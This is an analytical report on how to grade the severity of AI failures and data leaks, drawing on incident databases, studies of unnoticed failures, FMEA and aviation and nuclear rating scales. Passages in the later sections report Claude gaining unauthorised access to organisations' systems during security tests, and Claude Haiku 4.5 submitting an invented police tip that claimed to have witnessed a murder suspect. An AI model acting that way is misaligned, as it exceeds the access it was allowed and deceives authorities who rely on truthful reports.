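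The 4 million figure is rough because it applies OpenAI's rates to every chatbot. It also counts inadequate replies, many of which may have done no lasting damage. Even so, the databases and the estimate differ by a factor of at least 36.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations of this kind tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while inadequate replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to a third, while the databases recorded many more cases over the same period.

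Data failures raise the same difficulty. The Copilot email fault is one entry in the OECD monitor, however many customers it affected. How to count a failure that spreads across many people or many deployments of one model is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The MIT data include fields for the number of people, notes on missing information and a confidence rating, which Giudici and colleagues did not use. These fields are the closest thing to a record of scope in any of these databases, but they depend on the same reports, so the model can fill in the number of people only if somebody has published it.

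### What news coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

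Incident databases tend to capture sudden, dramatic harm to someone who speaks English and has the means to complain. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem.

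The OECD monitor might have no entry for the Copilot fault if customers hadn't complained or a journalist hadn't noticed Microsoft's alert. AIAAIC's definition excludes undiscovered cases because it counts only an event that "becomes public".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale also misses harm that builds up across many events, because it rates one incident at a time. For example, an assistant might regularly reveal a little more about colleagues than it should without ever causing an event worth reporting.

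News stories are also harder to classify than technical records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) covers 6,639 incidents that three language models sorted by type. Of these, 6,297 came from security advisories and 342 from AIAAIC, whose entries read like journalism. The paper treats the AIAAIC counts as the weaker measurement.

### Privacy cases

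Several researchers have used incident databases to study privacy. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites a taxonomy of AI privacy risks based on a review of 321 reported incidents. The research for *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) started with 36 AIID incidents in education and employment. The lead author mapped 35 of them to at least one concern, and 12 involved privacy.

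Those 12 cases involved AI systems that captured or misused biometric, audio or text data, mostly in schools. Many of the systems were meant to collect such data, and pupils or parents could tell they were being monitored. People are much less likely to notice an AI office assistant reading the wrong folder. The sample covers only two sectors, but it suggests that privacy entries overrepresent surveillance that people noticed relative to leaks that went unnoticed.

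The count also depends on how researchers define their categories. Allmendinger and colleagues put exposed personal data under privacy, but they put an attack on an AI system under security even if it leaked data. By those rules the Copilot email fault would probably count as a privacy incident and a theft of emails through EchoLeak as a security incident, although the second seems worse for the person whose data leaked. AIID's summer 2026 roundup also splits such cases across groups. Atherton put an incident at Meta, in which an AI agent's advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees, under agents and cybersecurity. The "privacy" group consists largely of faked images and misused likenesses.

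*Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), a study of digital privacy incidents in general, uses finer categories, with separate codes for improper collection, disclosure, transfer and use of data, and for data types such as location, device use, pictures and biometrics. A record coded this way would give a grader most of what they need to score the sensitivity of the data, the first term of ENISA's formula.

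Companies rarely disclose these cases in their reports to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents of all kinds with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so a company may have told its customers or a regulator instead, as Microsoft did with its service alert. But *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues more broadly that without a legal duty, companies have little incentive to admit harm publicly.

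The number of people affected is available only when someone chooses to release it. The OECD monitor published two other privacy cases in November 2026, both from South Korea, that show the difference disclosure makes.

| Case | Reported extent | OECD harm type |
|---|---|---|
| Employee uploaded facial photos to ChatGPT | 189 people | Human or fundamental rights |
| Security firm broke into business data at Anthropic | Over 100 Korean corporate accounts | Human or fundamental rights |
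| Copilot email fault | Unknown | Human or fundamental rights |

In the first case, a government agency could count the photos and notify the people in them. Each entry's text includes the numbers, but they don't affect its label.

### The Copilot fault under two labels

The OECD monitor and Microsoft classified the same fault on two-step scales that measure different things.

| | Microsoft | OECD monitor |
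|---|---|---|
| Label | Advisory | AI incident |
| Alternative | Incident | AI hazard |
| Deciding factor | Whether the service keeps running | Whether harm has already happened |
| Who decided | The vendor | A language model reading the news |
| Number affected | Not disclosed | Not recorded |

Microsoft labeled the Copilot failure an "advisory", the lower of its two labels, and the OECD monitor labeled it an "incident", the higher of its own two. The labels are compatible because Copilot can stay available while it violates someone's rights. A reader who sees both may still conclude that one organization misjudged the severity.

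The disagreement is about whether the bug caused unauthorised access to private emails. The monitor's AI-generated explanation is that it did, but Microsoft denies this. The model that wrote the explanation worked from news articles and had no access to Microsoft's logs, so its label is weak evidence against Microsoft's account.

### Using the records to grade a failure

The databases are good evidence that a kind of failure has happened. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI assistant could ignore a confidentiality label can find the Copilot case, and an insurer can find examples of the harms that followed other failures. The OECD monitor's broad coverage is useful for this purpose, and a few duplicate entries matter little.

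Incident databases can also provide a minimum count of harms, if the user reads the entries. AIID includes allegations and near misses, and the OECD monitor includes duplicates, so a raw total isn't a safe minimum. Mengesha and colleagues narrowed 77 matches to four harms by checking the entries by hand. They argue that harm goes unreported so often that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

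Incident databases are less useful for estimating how often failures occur. AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of faked election media led him to search the local press and work backwards, and he warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The OECD monitor's total has grown quickly, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Calculating a failure rate for Copilot would also require a denominator, such as the number of labelled emails it handled correctly, which only Microsoft could supply.

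The databases can't yet calibrate a severity scale. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 AIID incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. Better models will not remove this uncertainty. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found ChatGPT of limited use for tagging AI security incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 closely matched a human coder (kappa 0.92) on 100 of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents, but both chose categories based on the same articles, and neither could count victims the articles didn't mention.

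If a security team scored the MIT tracker's incidents with CVSS or AIVSS and got a similar ranking, the agreement might only mean that both rankings relied on the same news stories. A proper test would need cases in which someone later established who saw the data and what happened to the people affected. For leaks, that information is usually in a company's logs or a regulator's files, and the EU AI Act does not require authorities to publish the serious-incident reports they receive.

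## How often do AI failures go unnoticed, and should that raise the grade?

An incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many go unnoticed. Researchers have studied this by reading chat logs, checking how public failures came to light, and keeping full records of a single system. Their figures range from 38% to 79%, but each study defines "unnoticed" differently, and none deals mainly with leaks.

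### What the studies measured

The highest figure for unnoticed failures comes from ordinary chats. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT exchanges from April 2023 to May 2024. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures, such as a confident wrong answer or a reply that missed what the user wanted. Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

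The 79% figure is based on transcripts, which may not show what users noticed. A user who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes the answer, and abrupt endings were the most common pattern among the failures. Also, 63% of the sampled conversations contained only one user message, so they could not include a complaint about the answer. The share of invisible failures fell to 50% in longer conversations.

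The labels also come from language models. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of a 10,000-conversation test set (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same short summary of signals, such as a user expressing frustration. When they worked from the transcripts instead, kappa fell to 0.62.

To see whether the result still holds, Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most remaining failures were still invisible. The method made the second finding almost inevitable, because no user saw the new answers.

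These are failures of quality, and a leak may be even harder to spot from the chat. An assistant that accurately summarises a confidential email gives the user no reason to complain, and the person whose secret it revealed isn't in the conversation. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can check the answer. That fits this reasoning but doesn't test it.

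*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 failures serious enough to become public, drawn from sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and the failure came to light only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The cases aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the true share could be from about 37% to 69%.

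Five of the 19 silent incidents are faults in evaluation systems, a category that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents are silent, or 45%. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed every time, but did not check whether they were silent. The set also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which few people would call AI.

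The differences between types of failure are more useful than the total. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as an overloaded server, was silent, and the median time to detection was two hours. In the safety and compliance category, which includes leaks of personal data, 8 of 13 were silent and the median was 72 hours. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a service responds and how fast, so it doesn't detect an assistant that responds promptly but reveals the wrong file.

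A lower figure comes from companies with professional monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025), which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. A person can report a fault within minutes, so this figure measures gaps in the monitoring, not how long failures went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly across many people, the provider may be able to detect it only through reports from those affected.

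### How long the silence lasts

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows how long silent failures last and who ends them, but not how common they are, because it covers only silent failures. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and digests. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator looked healthy.

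The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, typically because a digest looked shallow or a report never arrived. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Checks that Wu added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

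In one incident, an error message from a web request ended up among the notes a model was summarising. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. An ordinary program would probably have sent nothing, or something obviously broken.

The 60-day failure matters more for data leaks. Backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system had denied permission. The tools Wu used to investigate had the same restriction and returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. A company searching an assistant's audit log for signs of a leak could make the same mistake. An empty log might mean that nothing happened, or that the log never covered the relevant folder.

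Wu's study covers one system, one unusually attentive owner and eight weeks. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without an outside check. The system had been running for only about three months, so no failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that.

### Failures that are still silent

All of these figures leave out failures that nobody has found yet. Wu's 22 incidents had all been noticed before the study ended, and Bajaj's 36 had all become public. A chat log comes closer to a full record, but a model reading it can miss an error that only an expert would recognise.

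The same gap distorts detection times. Suppose ten leaks begin on the same day. A company finds seven within a week and still hasn't found the other three a year later. Its records will show that it detects leaks within a week.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

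Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly strong evidence that the search did not miss other serious failures of this kind, but Claude would not have seen any that the initial scan failed to flag.

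Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many leaks both missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose an audit finds 40 leaks, complaints reveal 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Complaints revealed a quarter of the leaks the audit found. If they also revealed a quarter of all leaks, there were 120. The two lists together contain 60, so another 60 remain unknown.

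The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, and for leaks they probably aren't. Both searches miss a leak that leaves no log entry and that the person concerned never hears about, so the true total is likely to be higher.

### The false police tip

Outsiders rarely learn the exact dates a silent failure began and ended. An exception was a 2026 case in which Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The case involved invented information rather than a leak, but it raises the same question of how to grade the delay.

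Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including Claude Haiku 4.5 submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

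One of the pages belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

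Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then, but they found it in the website's records once they knew to look, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far, including this one, had "minimal real-world impact", and rated the behaviours as much less severe than its earlier security incidents. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was grading the failures' effects and the police were objecting to how long one of them stayed hidden.

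Judged by outcome alone, Anthropic's account of this case is hard to fault. If the investigators count as the patient, the tip would be a B on the clinical harm index, an error that never reached the patient. But the spam filter limited the harm, and ABC News notes that officials did not explain why it caught the tip. Had the tip reached a detective, the police would have had no warning for 81 days that the witness did not exist. The delay therefore added considerably to the potential harm, though not to the actual harm.

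### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long had a method that gives detection its own score. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways in which a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- severity, or how bad the effect would be;
- occurrence, or how often the cause is likely to arise;
- detection, where 1 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure and 10 means that they can't.

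In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team rates each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team usually works on the highest numbers first. FMEA began in the US military in the 1940s, and the car industry later made it routine.

The table applies it to two invented failures of a hospital's AI assistant.

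| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a patient's full record to an outside address; a mail filter stops nearly every attempt | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Includes staff members' private phone numbers in replies to colleagues; nothing checks for this | 4 | 4 | 10 | 160 |

The phone numbers come out more than twice as urgent as the medical records. That order arguably makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because the filter already stops most of the medical record leaks and nothing stops the phone number leaks. It would be a strange order for a severity grade. Even for deciding what to fix first, the right order depends on how many medical records get past the filter and how much worse a leaked record is than a leaked phone number, and the ratings don't measure either.

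The deeper flaw is that the ratings are ordinal. A 10 for detection is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is five times worse, and multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. If the designers of the severity scale had numbered its ten steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 100, every failure would keep its place in the order of severity. But the leaked record would score 81 × 4 × 2 = 648 and the phone numbers 16 × 4 × 10 = 640, so the record would come first. The priority therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. CERT/CC's researchers made the same complaint about the weights in CVSS.

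Multiplying the ratings has other odd effects. Raising the detection rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by only 11%. A potentially fatal failure that is rare and fairly easy to catch (10 × 2 × 3) gets the same score, 60, as a trivial one that nobody can catch (2 × 3 × 10).

Teams often base the occurrence rating on past reports, so they can underrate failures that go unnoticed. Suppose a failure of severity 4 happens often enough to deserve an 8 for occurrence, and no check can detect it. Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection should give 4 × 8 × 10 = 320. If few cases come to light, the team may rate occurrence at 2 and get 80. The detection rating is supposed to raise the priority of hidden failures, but the lower occurrence rating can cancel much of the increase. Bajaj proposes a "failure budget", a cap on severity-weighted failures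 per 1,000 requests, which has a similar weakness. It counts only observed failures, so a system whose failures are all silent stays within budget.

In 2019 AIAG and VDA, the main car-industry bodies in the United States and Germany, published a joint handbook that replaced the product with an "action priority" of High, Medium or Low. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. With the ratings above, the leaked record is High and the phone numbers are Medium.

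Detection still affects the result in the new table, mostly for severe failures. A failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3 moves from Low to High as detection gets worse, while one with a severity of 2 or 3 and the same occurrence stays Low however hard it is to detect. The entries are still based on expert judgement, as are those in the lookup table that FIRST adopted for CVSS 4.0.

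The handbook also added a separate analysis for faults that develop while the customer is driving. It replaces the detection scale with a monitoring scale, which rates whether the car or the driver will detect the fault in time to prevent harm. The monitoring scale is better suited to an AI assistant that leaks data, since the ordinary detection scale is about catching a fault before the product leaves the factory.

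### The healthcare version

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, adapted FMEA for healthcare in the early 2000s and left out the detection score. Staff rate severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiply them into a hazard score of up to 16, so the method still multiplies ordinal ratings, though on a smaller scale. They then answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

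A hazard normally goes forward if it scores 8 or more. A lower-scoring hazard goes forward only if it is a single-point weakness, meaning that this failure alone would bring down the whole process. For each hazard that goes forward, staff ask whether an effective control already exists, and then whether the hazard is so obvious that it needs no control. They stop if either answer is yes.

The phone numbers, with a severity of 1 and a probability of 2, have a hazard score of 2, and the analysis ends there unless the failure is a single-point weakness. Being hard to detect can keep a serious hazard on the list, but it can't promote a minor one. The leaked record might score 4 × 2 = 8 and go forward, and the decision would then depend on whether the mail filter counts as effective. A hospital that trusted its filter would stop the analysis there, which is reasonable only if somebody has tested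 the filter recently. Copilot's customers also had a control of this kind, and most had no reason to think it had stopped working.

### The case for raising the grade

Late discovery can make the harm worse. A fault that exposes 50 records a day will have exposed 100 if someone finds it after two days, and 3,000 if they find it after sixty.

Late discovery also takes away remedies. A person who learns of a leak early can change a password before a thief uses it, or warn a bank before a fraudster calls. A manager who learns the same afternoon that an assistant has sent a draft to the wrong team can ask them to delete it, but that request has little value three months later. Evidence is lost too, because many systems delete logs after a fixed period. A company that discovers a leak after its logs have expired may never be able to establish the leak's scope.

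If a leak gets the same grade whether its owner noticed it in an hour or a year, the grade gives the owner no reason to pay for monitoring. CVSS has this weakness, and the Opacity factor in AIVSS does little to correct it.

### The case against

Detectability describes the monitoring, not the harm. Suppose two clinics each let one stranger read one patient's diagnosis on the same day. The first clinic finds out the next morning and the second a year later, but nobody could have done anything about it in either case. Both patients lost the same privacy. A higher grade for the second clinic's failure would be a judgement on the clinic, which may well deserve it, but a reader would think the patient had been harmed more.

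Adding points for delay may also count the delay twice. In the example of 50 records a day, the sixty-day leak is worse because it exposed 3,000 records, so a grader who takes those records into account has already accounted for the sixty days.

If unnoticed failures are as common as the studies suggest, raising their grade would also do little to separate one AI failure from another. It would raise the grade of half or more of all failures, which mostly moves the whole scale upwards. It would also raise the grade of a confident wrong answer about a film for the same reason as that of an undetected leak of medical records.

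A harsher grade for old failures can also discourage organizations from looking for them, as breach rules that presume harm do. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept looking, and such a grade would have increased the penalty for finding it.

The double-counting objection seems the strongest of these, but it applies only when the grader knows the scope. If the grader has a full count of the people affected and a fair idea of what they lost, how long the failure went unnoticed adds little. Otherwise, that duration may be the best evidence of scope, because a fault that ran for a year has probably affected more people than the same fault running for a day.

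### A separate field for time undetected

Another option is to leave the grade alone and record the delay beside it. Wu argues that an incident report on an AI agent should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, because those two facts provide most of the useful information about such failures. Wu also suggests that operators publish the distribution of these delays as a measure of reliability. Bajaj records separately each incident's severity, how far its effects spread, whether detection was immediate, delayed or silent, and how many hours detection took.

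Recording the dates when a failure happened, was noticed and was first reported separates the time taken to notice it from the time taken to tell anyone. A single duration would combine these delays, which are different problems with different people responsible.

| | False police tip | Copilot email fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 18 July 2026 | 21 January 2026, according to Microsoft |
| Somebody noticed | 28 September | 21 January |
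| Who noticed | Anthropic | Customers |
| Those affected could learn of it | 7 October | 3 February |
| Time undetected | 72 days | Unclear |
| Time from notice to disclosure | 9 days | 13 days |

By these dates, Anthropic was slow to notice its failure, and Microsoft took even longer to disclose its own. A single grade could not show both delays, but the dates do, without any arithmetic on ordinal scales. Readers can also check the entries, whereas a detection rating from 1 to 10 is a judgement.

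The main drawback of a separate field for time undetected is that teams would probably ignore it, since they sort their repair queues by grade. Many customers ignore the optional CVSS metrics in the same way. Teams would be more likely to use the field if a rule attached a consequence to it, such as a mandatory search for similar failures whenever one went undetected for more than 30 days. This would address the worry about monitoring without changing the grade.

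The field also depends on knowing when the failure started. Claude's tip had a timestamp, but Microsoft has not disclosed when the Copilot defect entered the code, so it could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

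## How should a grade show what is not yet known?

A grader who does not know when a failure began, how many people it affected or who, if anyone, read the data still has to record something, because a repair team needs to sort its queue that day and a regulator has to decide whether to investigate. People who grade software flaws, reactor accidents and near misses between aircraft have all faced this problem and settled on quite different answers.

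### Two failures and three rankings

Suppose a company finds two failures in its AI assistant. The company knows from its logs that Failure A exposed 2,000 customer records. There is a 90% chance that Failure B exposed nothing and a 10% chance that it exposed 100,000 records. All the records are equally sensitive.

| Ranked by | Failure A | Failure B | Worse failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | 2,000 | 0 | A |
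| Expected outcome | 2,000 | 10,000 | B |
| Worst outcome | 2,000 | 100,000 | B |

Ranking by the most likely outcome ignores unlikely disasters, however large. Ranking by the worst outcome would put B first even if the chance of a leak were one in a million. The expected outcome (0.1 × 100,000) accounts for both size and chance, but graders rarely have a good estimate of the probability. B overtakes A once the chance of a leak passes 2%, so a grader who can't tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance can't rank the two failures this way.

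The rankings differ only because nobody knows B's scope. A is worse on every measure if B's logs show that it exposed nothing, but B is worse on every measure if they show 100,000 exposed records. So it can make sense to read B's logs first, whichever ranking the company prefers.

Whether it does depends on how long the review takes. Suppose the company has one response team, which needs a day to deal with either failure and a tenth of a day to read B's logs. Each exposed record adds one record-day for each day until the team has dealt with the failure that exposed it.

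| Order of work | Expected record-days |
|---|---|
| A, then B | 2,000 + 2 × 10,000 = 22,000 |
| B, then A | 10,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 14,000 |
| Log review, then the worse failure | 0.9 × 2,200 + 0.1 × 114,200 = 13,400 |

In the last row, the team finds B empty nine times out of ten and finishes A after 1.1 days. Otherwise, it finishes B after 1.1 days and A after 2.1. The gain over starting with B is small, and it disappears if the review takes more than 0.15 of a day. But the review also usually saves the team a wasted day. If the logs would take a week to read, the team should start on B straight away.

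A severity grade measures harm, so it cannot show how much effort it would take to find out what is not yet known. A grader has to record that effort separately.

### Assuming the worst

The simplest rule assumes the worst case and gives B the grade for 100,000 records. The NVD does the same when it scores an undisclosed flaw 10.0, and HIPAA's presumption of a breach is similar. OWASP's defaults for AIVSS also lean towards the worst case, since they assume weak defences. Like HIPAA's presumption, the rule gives a system's owner a reason to investigate.

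The strongest objection to grading by the worst case is that everything becomes Critical, and the grades no longer show which faults to fix first. This is especially likely with AI assistants. An assistant can often read a user's whole mailbox, so the worst case for almost any fault is a leak of all of it. A company with forty faults of unknown scope would have to grade all forty Critical.

One reply is that the default can end when evidence arrives. Once the team reads B's logs, the grade most likely falls to the bottom of the scale, and the order of the queue improves as more reviews come in. I find this convincing for a company that holds its own logs. It is weaker for a hosted service, where the customer can check only its own records and the vendor may never publish a total. The worst-case grade would then stay because the vendor said nothing, and readers could mistake it for a finding.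 The default also has to end only on evidence, because if it ended after a fixed time, a vendor could get a lower grade by waiting.

Another answer is to assume the worst on some questions and require evidence on others. Spring and colleagues do this in SSVC, a decision-tree method for software flaws that they proposed to replace CVSS. An organisation that knows nothing about its own setting should assume that the flawed system is open to the internet and that a failure would cause major harm to people's safety and cripple essential work. But if an adequate search finds no sign of an attack or of working attack code, it should record "none". With those answers, their example tree gives "scheduled", the second lowest of four priorities.

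That restores the sorting for software flaws, because attack code tends to appear in public, where people can search for it. For a silent leak, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The grader would first have to show that the logs covered the folder in question.

### Credible escalation and remaining barriers

Aviation safety staff grade thousands of events in which nobody was hurt. Their method, event risk classification, grades each event by how bad the accident would credibly have been if the event had escalated into one, and by how effective the remaining barriers were. Grading by actual outcome would make nearly all of these events trivial, and grading by the worst imaginable outcome would make nearly all of them catastrophic.

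The answers select a cell in a grid of scores from 1 to 2,500, according to ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations aviation agency. The wording of the first question can change the score. ICAO asks for the most credible accident, which after a burst tyre on landing might be an overrun with a few injuries, while the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) asks for the worst credible one, which might kill several people.

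The ATSB has turned the method into automatic rules. Taylor (2021), in *Event Risk Classification (ERC)*, illustrates them with bird strikes. A strike on a single-engined aircraft scores 1 if nothing else is known and 2 if the bird went into the engine. If the engine lost power, the credible accident involves up to six deaths and the remaining barriers are minimal, so the score rises to 101, which counts as medium risk. More than 11,000 strikes on multi-engined aircraft matched the default rule that scores 1, and few strikes matched any rule that leads to medium risk.

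The wider figures show the same kind of sorting. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, studied the ATSB's grades for two classes of airport in *Occurrence types* (2024) and found that 6% of occurrences at one class and 14% at the other were medium or high risk. So people can grade by potential harm without putting most events at the top of the scale. These figures don't support grading by worst case alone, though, because the question about barriers keeps most events low.

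The European Union has its own version, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) made binding on national aviation authorities from January 2021. A letter gives the severity of the worst likely accident, up to X for more than 100 possible deaths. A digit from 0 to 9 shows how much protection was left, based on eight weighted barriers. The grader marks each barrier as known or assumed, so the record shows which parts of the grade are uncertain.

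The score is then the same whether a grader has tested a barrier or only assumed that it works. Suppose an airliner crosses a runway in front of another, and an alert pilot stops in time. The pilot's awareness has a weight of 2. The barriers behind it are the warning system (3), a late recovery (1) and luck or physical protection (1). If all of them would have worked, the weights add up to 7, which gives X4, an "elevated" risk. If the warning system was broken, they add up to 4, which gives X2, a "high" risk with a numerical value a hundred times greater. A grader who only assumes that the warning system worked gets the same X4 as one who has tested it.

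In the Copilot fault, the remaining barrier was each user's own permissions, which Microsoft says held. Microsoft may know that they did, but everyone else is assuming it, and under the EU's rule both would assign the same reassuring score.

ICAO lists other limits. The method needs a model of the field's barriers, and nobody seems to have agreed on one for AI assistants. The method was last reviewed in 2010, the group that wrote it no longer meets, and its designers never meant it for use outside aviation. A more serious difficulty is that someone grading a leak is often unsure what happened. Aviation graders usually know how the flight ended, and their uncertainty is about what could have happened.

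### "Unknown", ranges and refusing to grade

A grader can also mark an answer as unknown. AHRQ's scale for patient harm allows this for the duration of an injury, and MITRE's rubric for medical devices keeps each "Unknown" visible in the vector. This option lets graders record uncertainty honestly, and their use of it can be counted, but later uses of the grades tend to omit it, as NHS England's published figures did.

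Marking a value "unknown" also discards information. A company that can't say whether Failure B exposed 0 or 100,000 records still knows that it didn't expose ten million. Spring and colleagues therefore have the analyst list every value that is still possible and cross values off as facts come in, instead of using an "I don't know" marker. If an attacker's gain from a flaw can be rated "laborious", "efficient" or "super effective", and the analyst has ruled out only the last, the entry is "laborious" and "efficient". Listing all three means that the analyst considered the question but ruled nothing out.

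A list or range works best when it is narrow. For Failure B the range would be 0 to 100,000, which is accurate but gives the repair team little help.

Mengesha and colleagues, whose framework tracks trends in AI harm, decline to give a figure when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, or when experts can't agree. They treat abstention as a finding because it shows a regulator which data are missing. They couldn't classify two of their example cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported, so nobody knows how many people were exposed.

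Abstaining is reasonable for a trend, because a regulator can wait a year for better data, but it could be harmful for a single leak. A fault without a grade probably goes to the bottom of the queue, and a vendor that kept no logs would always have a range wide enough to qualify for abstention. If a refusal to grade triggered a search for evidence within a few days, it would do roughly what the log review does for Failure B. NCC MERP's category D works a little like this, because the need to check on a patient raises the grade.

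### Confidence as a separate label

Assessors can record doubt separately from the severity grade, whereas ENISA's half point and the old Report Confidence metric in CVSS adjust the grade itself. Separate labels distinguish "High severity, low confidence" from "Medium severity, high confidence".

Mengesha and colleagues give each trend the confidence label of the weakest estimate behind it. With medium confidence, they classed harm from chatbots in conversations about suicide as "mitigating", meaning that the risk per conversation was falling while use grew. They also ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the usage estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

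Those three percentages are more useful than the word "medium" because they show which way the answer might be wrong. A confidence label alone does not show this, since "low, with low confidence" could describe a fault that might turn out to be trivial or one that might turn out to be a disaster. Confidence labels therefore work better alongside a range than in place of one. Assessors should also state what they are confident about, because they can be very sure that Copilot's control failed and very unsure who saw the results.

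### Provisional grades and the nuclear scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the best-known scheme with a procedure for correcting its first grade. It runs from Level 0 to Level 7, and its designers aimed for each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. When facts are missing, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) recommends issuing a provisional rating promptly, then a final one with an explanation of any difference.

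A grader rates an event on three criteria and uses the highest result. The criteria are the effect on people and the environment, the damage to the barriers inside a plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safety provisions that prevent an accident. The last criterion exists because most events hurt nobody, and a scale based only on actual consequences would rate them all zero. A failure of safety provisions that has no consequences can be rated Level 3 at most.

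This is a good model for a failed data control. A broken confidentiality rule would score above zero even if nobody saw anything, but below a proven disclosure. For some facilities, INES also lets a grader add a level when one cause disables several safeguards at once, which resembles a single code error breaking the same rule for many customers.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011 tested the provisional rating. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) reviews what graders knew in the first days.

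| Criterion | What graders knew | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Nothing about the size of the release | 0 to 7 |
| Barriers inside the plant | Nothing firm about whether the core had melted | 0 to 5 |
| Defence in depth | Cooling had failed | 3 |
| Overall | | 3 to 7 |

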